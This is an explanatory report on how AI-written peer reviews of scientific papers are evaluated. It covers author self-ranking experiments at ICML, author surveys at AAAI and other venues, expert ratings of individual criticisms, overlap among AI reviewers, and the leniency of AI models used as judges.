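*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* acknowledged in 2021 that the method also gives authors a reason to submit weak papers. An author could add a poor paper and rank it last. If it gets a lucky 6 while a better paper gets an unlucky 5, the conference adjusts both scores to 5.5, and the better paper gains half a point. Conferences take place every year, so authors could learn such tricks by trial and error even if nobody used them at first.

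### The experiments at ICML

The ICML conference collected its 2023 rankings straight after the submission deadline and told authors that their answers would not affect decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* analyses the results for 2,592 papers.

The rankings partly predicted review scores and acceptance. The papers that authors ranked highest had an average review score of 4.80 out of 10 before the rebuttals, compared with 4.50 for those they ranked lowest. The conference accepted about 38% of the highest-ranked papers and 26% of the lowest-ranked. Still, in 42.2% of cases an author's lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as their highest-ranked one. Authors had predicted this rate fairly accurately, estimating 36.6% on average.

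The researchers also tested whether adjusting the scores made them more accurate. Since nobody knows a paper's true quality, they picked one review's score at random and checked how well it predicted the average of the paper's other scores. For authors with two submissions, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.55 to 2.17, about 15%. For the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, the error fell from 2.16 to 1.00. Longer rankings help more because they provide more comparisons, though two authors are too few to say how much more.

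These results show that authors know something useful and will share it when nothing depends on the answer. They are much weaker evidence of how honest authors would be if their answers had consequences. In an anonymous survey, where authors could admit without penalty that they would change their ranking, only 59.4% said they would probably give the same one if the conference used it to make decisions. Some of the others may have been unsure.

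In 2026, ICML cautiously used rankings in its actual review process for the first time. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference calculates adjusted scores but doesn't accept or reject papers on that basis. It tells area chairs when the adjusted score differs a lot from the reviewers' score, so that they can look at the paper again or recruit another reviewer. Area chairs don't learn which score was higher, so an author who exaggerates the quality of a paper may draw attention to it without knowing whether the attention will help. Authors can also skip the ranking or declare all their papers equal, which leaves the scores unchanged.

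Su's proof does not fully cover this arrangement. It assumes that authors benefit from the adjusted scores themselves, but ICML uses them only to flag papers. The conference also averages the adjusted scores from different co-authors, which *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* says does not generally guarantee honest rankings. Honesty at ICML 2026 probably depends more on the low stakes than on the proof. The conference is also running a randomised experiment on the effects of ranking length. In May, Su and colleagues expected to report findings later in the year.

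### Why ranking papers is different from disclosing flaws

The ranking method works by making authors choose between their own papers, which a question about a single paper does not do. Suppose a conference asked an author whether a paper deserved at least a 6. If the author said yes, the conference would raise any lower score to 6, and if the author said no, it would cut any higher score to 6. Every author would say yes, because that answer could never lower the score.

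Su proves that this problem is general. When each author has only one paper, no question with more than one possible answer will get a truthful reply from every author who meets the conditions. When each has several, a question can get truthful replies from all of them only if it amounts to comparing pairs of papers, and some questions of that kind still fail. A sealed list of weaknesses covers only one paper, so an author who admits to a failed run makes that paper look worse and gains nothing for any other.

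The proof means that the guarantee for rankings can't be applied to lists of flaws. It doesn't rule out honest disclosure, because it covers only the case where the conference can't check the author's answer and can only use it to adjust scores.

Rankings also contain too little detail to grade a reviewer's criticisms. An author's highest-ranked paper could even have the most serious hidden flaw, if its idea is also the most exciting. Authors seem to weigh promise heavily. In the ICML data, 22 papers later received more than 150 citations, and authors had ranked 17 of them highest among their submissions.

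Comparisons within one paper could still be useful. If a grader asked authors which of two criticisms is more serious, the authors could not dismiss both as trivial. But Su's proof does not cover this case either, and authors might still choose the criticism that is easier to fix.

### Safeguards for candour

Without a rule that guarantees honesty, a grader can still make it less damaging for authors to admit flaws and harder for them to change their answers later.

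Authors should submit the sealed list right after the submission deadline, when ICML collects its rankings, and should not be able to change it afterwards. Otherwise an author who liked a review could delete the weaknesses it missed. Someone other than the authors should decide which criticisms match the list, because the NeurIPS results suggest that authors would unintentionally be more generous to a favorable review.

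The list should not affect whether the conference accepts the paper. In 2023 the ICML researchers promised this and began their analysis only after the conference had announced its decisions. A grader could do the same by collecting the list at submission and leaving it unopened until decisions are announced. Asking for the list after the decision would be worse, because by then the authors have read the reviews and forgotten some of what they knew. Keeping the list out of the decision removes the main reason to hide a flaw from the conference, though authors may still worry about their reputation among colleagues.

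Anonymity would help with that worry, but it is harder to provide for a list of flaws than for a ranking. The ICML researchers removed names from their data and planned to delete it all by the end of 2024. A grader has to connect each list to its paper, and anyone who can identify the paper can usually identify its authors. A grader can more realistically promise confidentiality by showing the lists only to a few people outside the conference, publishing only totals, and deleting the lists when the grading is over. Co-authors should be able to submit their lists without showing them to each other, since a student may be more afraid of a supervisor than of the conference.

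A grader could also pay authors for each flaw that an outside expert confirms. Suppose the payment is $100 and an author thinks a flaw has an 80% chance of being confirmed, so listing it would earn $80 on average. If the author considers a leak as bad as losing $10,000, listing the flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 0.8%. With sums like these, payment can supplement a strong promise of confidentiality but can't replace it.

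Payment also creates problems. Authors could fill their lists with trivial flaws, so a grader would have to pay more for core flaws or limit the number of entries. Authors would also have less reason to list a suspicion, which is hard to confirm, than a failed run that appears in a log file. The payment must not depend on how well the AI reviewer does, because if authors earned more for flaws that the reviewer missed, they would have a reason to list the most obscure ones.

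None of these measures reveals a weakness that authors leave out. For a sample of papers, a grader could ask for the experiment logs and compare them with the authors' lists. If the logs include a failed run that is in neither the paper nor the list, the grader could ask the authors why they left it out.

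## How authors have rated AI reviews of their papers

Since 2023, researchers have collected roughly 2,000 ratings from authors who read AI reviews of their own papers. Most of these authors found the reviews useful. Their preference between AI and human reviews varies across studies, partly because the studies used different AI systems and set up the comparisons differently. All the ratings come from volunteers who knew that AI had written the review.

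### GPT-4 in 2023

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind. Its system sent GPT-4 at most 6,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from each paper in a single request. That covered an average ICLR paper but only about half of an average article in the *Nature* journals, and the model could not interpret figures. The team recruited 308 researchers in AI and computational biology through mailing lists and emails to authors of recent preprints, and offered each $20. Participants uploaded a paper they had written, read the feedback and filled in a questionnaire.

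Of these researchers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful. The paper's abstract also reports that 82.4% found it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. That figure includes the 20.4% who thought GPT-4 more helpful than human reviewers, the 20.1% who thought the two about equally helpful, and the 41.9% who thought GPT-4's feedback less helpful than many human reviews but more helpful than some. Counting this last group and the 17.5% who rated it below human feedback, about 59% of participants thought it worse than much of what they got from human reviewers.

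Participants complained most about vague feedback. Only 31% thought GPT-4's feedback was at least as specific as a peer reviewer's. Another part of the study suggests that the comments were less generic than that. About 31% of GPT-4's comments on papers in *Nature* journals matched a comment by a given human reviewer, but only 0.4% did when the researchers substituted its comments on a different paper from the same journal and category. So the comments were mostly about the right paper, and the authors probably wanted more technical depth. One wrote that the reviews didn't include much in-depth critique of how the paper's model was designed.

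The participants had opted in, and Liang and colleagues expected such people to be unusually interested in language models. GPT-4 is also far behind current AI reviewers, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### The AAAI pilot in 2025

The AAAI pilot is more informative because authors rated human and AI reviews on the same questions. Each of the 22,977 papers received a clearly labelled AI review from a system running on GPT-5 and at least two human reviews. OpenAI donated credits to cover the AI reviews, which cost less than $1 per paper.

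Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI. Respondents rated statements about the review on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The team received 5,834 responses, 3,075 from authors and the rest from reviewers and more senior members of the programme committee. Of the authors' responses, 2,500 were about human reviews and only 575 were about AI reviews.

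The table shows the difference between the average answers for AI and human reviews. Positive numbers favour the AI reviews.

| Statement about the review | Difference |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It made useful suggestions about presentation | +0.54 |
| It made useful suggestions about research design | +0.49 |
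| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| It contained technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

AI reviews also did better on a ninth criterion, by a smaller margin. All nine differences were statistically significant. Respondents apparently thought the AI reviews found more real errors than the human reviews but also made more mistakes, as one would expect from reviews that contain more criticisms.

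The exact figures in the table are not reliable estimates of what authors thought, because they combine the answers of authors and committee members. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Suppose that authors rated both kinds of review 0 on average and committee members rated both 0.5. The combined average would then be 0.36 for AI reviews and 0.17 for human reviews, a difference of almost 0.2 points unrelated to quality. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found consistently larger differences among authors, so authors did rate the AI reviews higher.

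Only authors were asked whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, the question most relevant to whether an AI reviewer finds what matters. Among them, 34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed. This response was much less favorable than the +0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. The two results are compatible because a point that is new to an author can be unimportant, or a human reviewer may have made it too.

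Of the committee members who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues compared thoroughness ratings from accepted and rejected authors to test whether rejected authors praised the AI reviews out of anger at the humans who had turned them down. Both groups rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so anger can't be the whole explanation, at least for thoroughness. Ratings of human reviews were also more spread out in both groups, so an author's best human review could easily have been more thorough than the AI review, even though the average one was not.

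The survey's main weakness is that its respondents may be unrepresentative. Authors rated at most 2.5% of the AI reviews, a figure that assumes every rating concerned a different paper. Among all respondents, 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% said they had not, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented. Afterwards, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. The authors who rated AI reviews were also not necessarily the ones who rated human reviews.

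The written comments are more critical than the average ratings. In 320 usable comments from authors and committee members, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking was also a common complaint. One author, who was otherwise impressed, wrote that the review sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

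### Studies in which human reviews did better

*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) describes two small trials with results less favourable to AI. One was at LifeCLEF 2025, where teams write up their entries to machine learning competitions about biodiversity, and the other was at CVWW 2026, a regional computer vision workshop. Authors received at least two human reviews and an AI review, which GPT-4o wrote at LifeCLEF and GPT-5.2 wrote at CVWW. The AI reviews played no part in decisions. Of the 159 authors invited, 56 (35%) gave usable answers, covering 40 papers.

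Most respondents (83.9%) said the AI review was useful when asked a yes-or-no question, and 82.1% had used at least some of it in the final version of their paper. Yet 53% at LifeCLEF and 62% at CVWW trusted it less than the human reviews, and a little under half at each venue found it less useful. About two thirds reported inaccuracies, mostly minor, but 16.1% reported comments that were clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant.

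The prompts caused some of the dissatisfaction. GPT-4o's first test reviews were too positive, so the organisers told it to act more like "Reviewer 2", the stereotypical hostile referee. Several LifeCLEF authors found the resulting reviews too strict, and some said that their competition reports were judged as full research papers. At CVWW, the prompt told GPT-5.2 that it was an expert reviewer for the leading computer vision conferences and asked it to identify weaknesses that should block acceptance. One author received two accepts and a weak accept from human reviewers, but an average of weak reject from the model. The author complained that the AI review had hugely amplified limitations that the paper openly acknowledged.

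That complaint is more about severity than truth. The author had already disclosed the limitations, so a grader who counted only correct criticisms would have given the AI review credit for raising them. A rating of the whole review combines judgments of severity and truth, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

Human reviewers had a clearer lead in a life sciences survey. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) contacted 408 authors whose preprints had been through Review Commons, a service that organises peer review without making a decision for any journal. The authors received a new review from qed 1.0, an AI system that breaks a paper into a tree of claims and marks gaps in the support for each. They compared it with the human reviews they already had. In all, 126 took part in at least some of the survey, and 109 rated the reviews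 from 0 to 5 on seven qualities.

The human reviews scored higher overall, and the AI came close only on clarity and politeness. One rated quality was "critical", which the researchers defined as accurately identifying the most relevant gaps. That is closer to recall of important weaknesses than anything in the AAAI table, although the ratings are still only impressions. Opinions varied a good deal. One author found the AI review much more to the point than the human reviews, while another wanted to use AI mainly for advance warning of "stock critiques".

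Mastboim and Rechavi founded the company behind qed, and Lemberger manages Review Commons. The result goes against the company's interest, which makes it more believable, but it also favors Review Commons, which supplied the human reviews. Lemberger and colleagues treat their findings as qualitative because the sample is small and the authors knew which reviews were AI-generated.

When 98 of the authors voted on how they would like AI reviews to be used, checking one's own paper before submission won easily. Few supported journals that rely mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor supervising. Similarly, 96.4% of Leblanc and Picek's respondents said they would consider using AI to check a paper before submitting it.

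### Feedback that only the authors saw

Google's Paper Assistant Tool offers that kind of private check and has the highest satisfaction figures of all. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that at STOC, authors signed up more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the trial ended, and 97% of survey respondents said they would use the tool again. The ICML programme followed in January 2026 and covered about 4,500 papers, and feedback took about half an hour on average. Of its 869 survey respondents, 92.1% would use the tool again.

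The published figures conflict on how many respondents found the feedback helpful. For ICML, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report that 73.3% of 869 respondents found it very or mostly helpful. The later research paper by Jayaram and colleagues gives 90.7%, based on 733 responses. Leaving out 136 responses can't explain the difference, because even if all of them had been unfavourable, the share would have risen only to about 87%. The two documents may group the answers differently, or one of them may contain a mistake. The lower figure is safer to use.

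The figures for STOC also vary, though less. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that 97% of the people who agreed to have their answers published found the feedback helpful. ICLR, which has since offered the tool to its own authors, gives a figure of 94% for STOC, and the research paper reports that 92.7% found the feedback very or mostly helpful.

The ICML retrospective also clarifies that the 35.4% who reported serious gaps in their theory were a share of authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% who ran new experiments were a share of those whose papers contained experiments. The proportions of all respondents must be lower.

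Google's researchers designed the tool and co-wrote every detailed account of it, and the respondents had chosen to use it. Nobody asked the respondents to compare it with human reviewers. A good score therefore means that they found the free feedback worth having before a deadline. That is a much easier test than AAAI's, where authors were rating AI reviews that human reviewers and area chairs could also read.

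### What authors did with the feedback

Rating a review takes almost no effort. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, measured authors' behaviour instead, in a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints from 150 fields. For 15,542 randomly chosen preprints, they emailed the authors a link to AI feedback, which included criticisms, alternative titles and a grammar check. They sent nothing for the other 15,478. The emails went out in June and August 2024, so the feedback came from a much older generation of models than those used at AAAI or ICML.

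Over the following month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revised versions, compared with 0.039 for the others, a statistically significant relative increase of 12.55%. This amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 80 across the feedback group.

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that affects all the surveys. The estimate includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But the comparison group received no email, and an email about a preprint may be enough to remind its authors that they meant to update it. Wang and colleagues considered sending that group a message without feedback, but thought people would dismiss it as spam.

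They give two reasons to think that authors responded to the content of the feedback. First, authors in the feedback group made somewhat more substantive changes, although this is only a tendency in an exploratory analysis. Second, among authors who had previously shown little sign of using AI to write, those in the feedback group used it slightly more over the following year. An estimated 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts was AI-generated, compared with 14.2% for the others. The second reason is weak, because an email promoting an AI tool could encourage people to use AI even if they ignored every criticism.

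The effect was concentrated among early-career researchers, those with fewer influential papers, and those outside English-speaking countries. Wang and colleagues suggest that these groups have less access to good feedback from peers. These researchers may also be more inclined to follow a review's advice, whether or not it is right.

Whether authors revise a paper is a poor measure of a review's accuracy. If an AI reviewer persuades them to add a pointless experiment, the new version counts in the review's favor. Authors may also abandon a paper when a review correctly shows that its central idea doesn't work, and never post another version.

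### Why the results differ

The table sets the surveys side by side.

| Study | AI reviewer | Authors rating AI reviews | Found them useful | Compared with human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 308 | 57.4% | Less helpful than many or all, for 59% |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 system, 2025 | 575 | 53.9%, including committee members | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
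| Leblanc and Picek | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, 2025–26 | 56 | 83.9% | More than half trusted AI less |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed 1.0, published 2026 | 109 | Rated by quality only | Humans ahead on five of seven qualities |
| Jayaram and colleagues, STOC | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think system, 2025 | 124 | 92.7% | Not compared |
| Jayaram and colleagues, ICML | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think system, 2026 | 869 | 73.3% | Not compared |

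Most CVWW authors trusted GPT-5.2 less than they trusted their human reviewers, even though it is newer than the GPT-5 model that AAAI used, so better models do not explain the pattern.

Verdicts probably explain more of the difference between AAAI and the two workshops, LifeCLEF and CVWW. At AAAI, the human reviews included ratings of the paper, many of them presumably low at such a selective conference, while the AI reviews had no score or recommendation. At the workshops, most respondents' papers had been accepted, so their human reviews were probably favourable, while the organisers had prompted the models to be tough and to recommend a decision. A bias towards favourable reviews as strong as the one Goldberg and colleagues measured at NeurIPS could lead authors to prefer the AI reviews at AAAI and the human reviews at the workshops, even if the reviews were equally good.

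The number of human reviewers matters too. AAAI's respondents rated one review at a time, whereas Lemberger and colleagues asked authors to compare a single AI review with the combined comments of typically three people. If each human reviewer independently found 30% of a paper's weaknesses, three together would find about 66%. An AI reviewer that found 50% would then compare well with each human at AAAI but badly with the group at Review Commons. The Review Commons authors also had time to consider the human comments, and perhaps act on them, before they saw the AI's.

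Knowing that a review came from a machine could lead authors to grade it too generously or too harshly. Some may have marked it generously because they were impressed that it understood the paper at all. In the AAAI survey, 55.6% of respondents said the AI review had shown capabilities beyond what they expected from AI. Others object to AI reviewing on principle. Some study designs can hide the source. In its *ai reviewing experiment*, NeurIPS plans to have area chairs assess reviews without knowing how much help the reviewers had from a language model. To hide the source from authors, a grader would have to remove obvious clues such as qed's tree of claims, for instance by rewriting every criticism in the same format and presenting them one at a time.

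Because the respondents were volunteers, all the surveys probably overstate how useful authors find AI reviews, but by different amounts. About 27% of the authors Lemberger and colleagues contacted rated the reviews, compared with 35% at the two workshops and at most a few per cent at AAAI. The ICML respondents had volunteered twice, once to use the tool and once to answer the survey.

The wording of the questions accounts for some of the remaining differences. Leblanc and Picek asked authors a yes-or-no question about whether the AI review was useful. AAAI's scale had a neutral option, which about a quarter of respondents chose. Excluding those respondents raises AAAI's figure from 53.9% to 73%, much closer to the 83.9% at the workshops. Workshop authors were also more likely to say that the AI review identified issues the human reviewers did not mention (80.4%, compared with 34.4% of AAAI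 authors), but only AAAI's question specified *important* points.

It is harder to tell whether the field affects authors' ratings. The only survey confined to the life sciences also used a different AI system and a different kind of comparison, so these three effects can't be separated.

Li's concern about having to answer every point doesn't explain the disagreement, because none of these studies required authors to satisfy the AI reviewer. At Review Commons and the two workshops, the AI reviews did not affect what happened to the papers, and only the authors saw the feedback from Google's tool. AAAI authors had the most reason to respond, since the committee could read the AI review. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to survey authors at four BMJ Group journals, but they too will keep the AI reviews out of the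 journals' decisions.

### What usefulness ratings leave out

Authors can find a review useful even if it contains many mistakes. At STOC, 92.7% of respondents found the Paper Assistant Tool's feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% thought it was mostly or entirely factual. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% found the feedback helpful even though they did not think most of it was factual. This is reasonable, because an expert can dismiss a false objection to a lemma in a few minutes, while catching one real error in time can save the paper. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff describe authors filtering out the noise and checking the rest.

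For the same reason, a high rating is weak evidence of precision. It is even weaker evidence of recall. Many AAAI authors and most workshop authors could compare the AI review with human ones, which would have revealed some of the problems the AI missed, but not those the human reviewers missed too.

Some of the surveys asked about accuracy. AAAI's respondents judged whether each review identified technical errors and whether it made any, and the 13 authors in *GoodPoint* judged the validity of individual criticisms. But in each case the authors made these judgments after reading the review. No published study appears to compare an AI review with weaknesses the authors listed beforehand. Newer work mostly follows the same pattern. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), junior researchers rated AI feedback on 30 of their own unfinished papers. University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated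 Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) announces the AAAI team's next survey, on the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at a language-processing conference.

Liang and colleagues came closest to an exception in 2023. They asked participants how well GPT-4's feedback matched what they thought or expected the significant issues with their paper to be. More than 70% saw at least a partial match, and 35% saw a considerable or substantial one. One participant noted that GPT-4's feedback included some limitations that the authors already knew about and the human reviewers had not mentioned, which is the kind of knowledge a sealed list is meant to capture. But the participants answered after reading the feedback, when it is easy to feel that you knew about a problem all along. They also didn't say which issues they had in mind, so nobody could count how many GPT-4 had missed.

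Asking authors whether a review raised the issues they expected can also rank reviewers in the opposite order from asking whether it raised new points. The invented paper's authors together know about weaknesses A to G but not H, I or J, and its two AI reviewers each find four of the ten. The first finds A, B, D and H, three of which the authors expected. The second finds D, H, I and J, only one of which they expected. The authors would prefer the first review if asked how well each matched their own concerns, and the second if asked, as AAAI asked its respondents, which raised points they hadn't considered.

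Collecting a list beforehand would have taken little extra work. At ICML, thousands of authors uploaded a paper and then waited about half an hour for the feedback. While they waited, they could have filled in a form listing the weaknesses they already knew about. The conference's reviewers would never have seen the answers, so authors would have had less reason to hide weaknesses than in most of the other studies. When the feedback arrived, they could have rated each criticism, which would have shown how many of the known weaknesses the tool found and how many valid ones it added.

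## Outside experts, editors and AI models as judges instead of authors

Authors know what happened in their own project, but they also care how its review turns out. Many researchers who grade AI reviewers have therefore used outside experts, journal editors or other AI models as judges. These judges have less at stake, but they also know less about the work, and some have judged reviews without seeing the paper.

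### How outside experts rated single criticisms

In the most detailed study of this kind, published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They worked only on papers they felt qualified to judge. Every paper had public referee reports and a public draft from before peer review, so the AI reviewers could read the version the referees had read. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in the versions available in December 2025. They could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, apart from a few sites that might hold the published paper or its referee reports.

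The experts answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? An expert with even a slight doubt had to answer no.
2. If it is correct, how significant is it? A "significant" criticism would help improve the paper, a "marginally significant" one might concern a typo or a point of style, and a review would be better without one that is "not significant".
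3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism that failed one question did not go on to the next. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the expert marked the criticism incorrect because the paper described the correction, with an equation, in its methods.

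Each expert also picked the paper's best and worst human referees. The table gives averages across papers. To pass all three questions, a criticism had to be correct, fully significant and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
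| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best referee by a statistically significant margin. The other two scored about the same as the best referee and clearly higher than the worst.

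GPT-5.2 leads only when reviewers are compared by the share of their criticisms that are good, instead of the number. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points and to leave out minor ones, which usually raises the share of good ones. The referees had no such limit and raised nearly nine points each on average. Across the whole study, 544 of the best referees' criticisms passed all three questions, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's, but the best referees also made more weak criticisms.

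Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. That is true of the number of good criticisms, but the limit probably raised the share of their criticisms that were good. It may also explain why the experts were less impressed when they compared whole reviews, judging GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best referee's in only 48.6% of their assessments.

The design favoured the humans in one way, because the experts who rated the criticisms also chose the best referee. A referee whose points happened to appeal to a particular expert was more likely both to be chosen and to have high ratings.

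### How often two experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second expert rated the same criticisms independently. The two experts agreed on correctness for 85.8% of 908 criticisms and on evidence for 88.0% of those that reached the third question. They agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time.

Much of the agreement in the two higher figures could be due to chance. Experts marked nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so two people giving that verdict at random at the same rate would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for correctness, 0.31 for significance and 0.12 for evidence. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the ratings are the same. On that measure, agreement was 0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for significance and 0.86 for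 evidence.

The most useful figure for grading an AI reviewer is how often a second expert agrees when the first judges a criticism wrong. The published agreement rates imply that this happened a little over a third of the time overall, about half the time for AI criticisms and only about a fifth of the time for human ones. Many AI mistakes may be plain misreadings, like the one about air pollution, which any expert can confirm by checking the paper. Disputes about human criticisms may more often be about matters of opinion.

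A single expert's verdict of "incorrect" is therefore weak evidence, and the study's instructions may be part of the reason. The first question covered both whether a criticism was true and whether it was clear, and one expert might have had a slight doubt that another did not share. Kim and colleagues also held no training session where the experts could agree on a standard.

The experts also had little time for each decision. They spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per criticism, including the time spent reading the paper. Half of the papers came with 18 or more files of code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's equations against its code, and admitted rarely doing this because it takes too long.

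The experts knew which reviews came from AI because the rating sheet labelled them. They also had no way of knowing about a failed run that the authors never mentioned, so an expert asked whether a method had been tested thoroughly could judge only the tests in the paper and its files.

The study also measures recall poorly. The experts rated existing criticisms instead of listing each paper's weaknesses themselves, so the results were unlikely to include flaws that no referee or AI reviewer had noticed. Kim and colleagues later built a test that measures recall against the human criticisms that two experts had both approved on all three questions. GPT-5.4 found 26.6% of them when limited to five points and 42.3% when allowed fifteen.

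### Overlap between reviewers

Reviewers who make different criticisms can catch problems that the others miss. Kim and colleagues therefore paired each criticism of a paper with every criticism from the paper's other reviewers. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same objection to the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and the researchers corrected the results for its known error rates.

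About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human referees and about 5% of the pairs from one human and one AI.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and share one, one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or about 6%. If they each make nine and share one, the figure is one in 81, or about 1%. Allowing for length, a typical AI criticism had roughly 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, while a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's. The AI reviewers therefore still overlapped about three times as much as the humans, perhaps partly because they all had the same instructions to look for the most important problems.

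A single AI reviewer is a reasonable addition to a human panel. It raised about 27% of a human referee's criticisms, roughly what another human would. No human had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the experts marked 82% of those correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the humans' criticisms, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans commented on.

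Newer models don't seem to have removed the problem. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight AI reviewers from different model families on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Even combined, the panels missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The errors in their scores were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, so eight AI reviewers scored papers only about as well as two or three humans. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None made the panel's judgments independent while also improving its scores.

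Some of the weaknesses the panels missed may not have been real, since human reviewers also make mistakes. Still, these results are a warning against using one AI model to grade another. If both tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, the grader will not mark the reviewer down for missing it, even if different companies built the two models.

### AI models in place of the experts

Kim and colleagues wanted to test future AI reviewers without another 469 hours of work, so they had AI models answer the same three questions. On the criticisms that two experts had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time on correctness, 56.7% on significance and 85.6% on evidence. The experts agreed with each other at similar rates.

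But a judge that marked every criticism correct would also have agreed with the experts nearly 90% of the time. The correctness figure therefore gives little evidence about whether an AI judge can identify wrong criticisms, which is the main thing a grader needs to know.

The results of the new test suggest that the AI judge was too generous. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three questions, whereas the experts had passed 60.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 75.5% and 53.1%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they were 53.4% and 50.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the new test used 78 of the 82 papers and a slightly newer version of the reviewing software. Kim and colleagues say the software changes did not affect how the reviewers behaved, so the judge's leniency probably explains much of the difference.

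The AI judge also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 was 10 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro according to the experts, but more than 35 points ahead according to the AI judge. One fault Kim and colleagues list is that AI judges are lenient towards technically detailed criticisms, which AI reviewers write a lot of.

### King and Worthington's comparison

In October 2026, King and Worthington relied mainly on an AI judge to compare human and AI reviews of 124 manuscripts. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to review social scientists' drafts before they go to a journal, and had 134 human reviews in total. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. The judge was GPT-5.5, which is made by a different company.

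GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews in each pair overall, then on up to seven topics such as methods, framing and sources. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed, so the human review never won.

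Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. They clearly preferred the AI reviews, choosing them in 26 of 30 judgments, though with so few judgments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

The manuscripts' authors rated only the human reviews. Of the 74 who answered a survey a week after receiving one, 65 rated it high or very high in quality. King and Worthington use this as evidence that the AI was compared with strong human reviews. It is good evidence of that, but it can't show which review the authors would have preferred. The Review Commons authors, who saw both kinds, rated the human reviews higher, although they were comparing a different AI system with several referees at once.

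### The critics and the robustness checks

The day before King and Worthington posted a revised version of their paper, the sociologist Hendrik Erz's *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026) collected several objections to the first version. According to Erz, the manuscripts were almost all quantitative, so the results may not apply to qualitative research. An AI model had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody had checked them against criteria written by people. There were also strong signs that the editors weren't specialists in the manuscripts' subjects.

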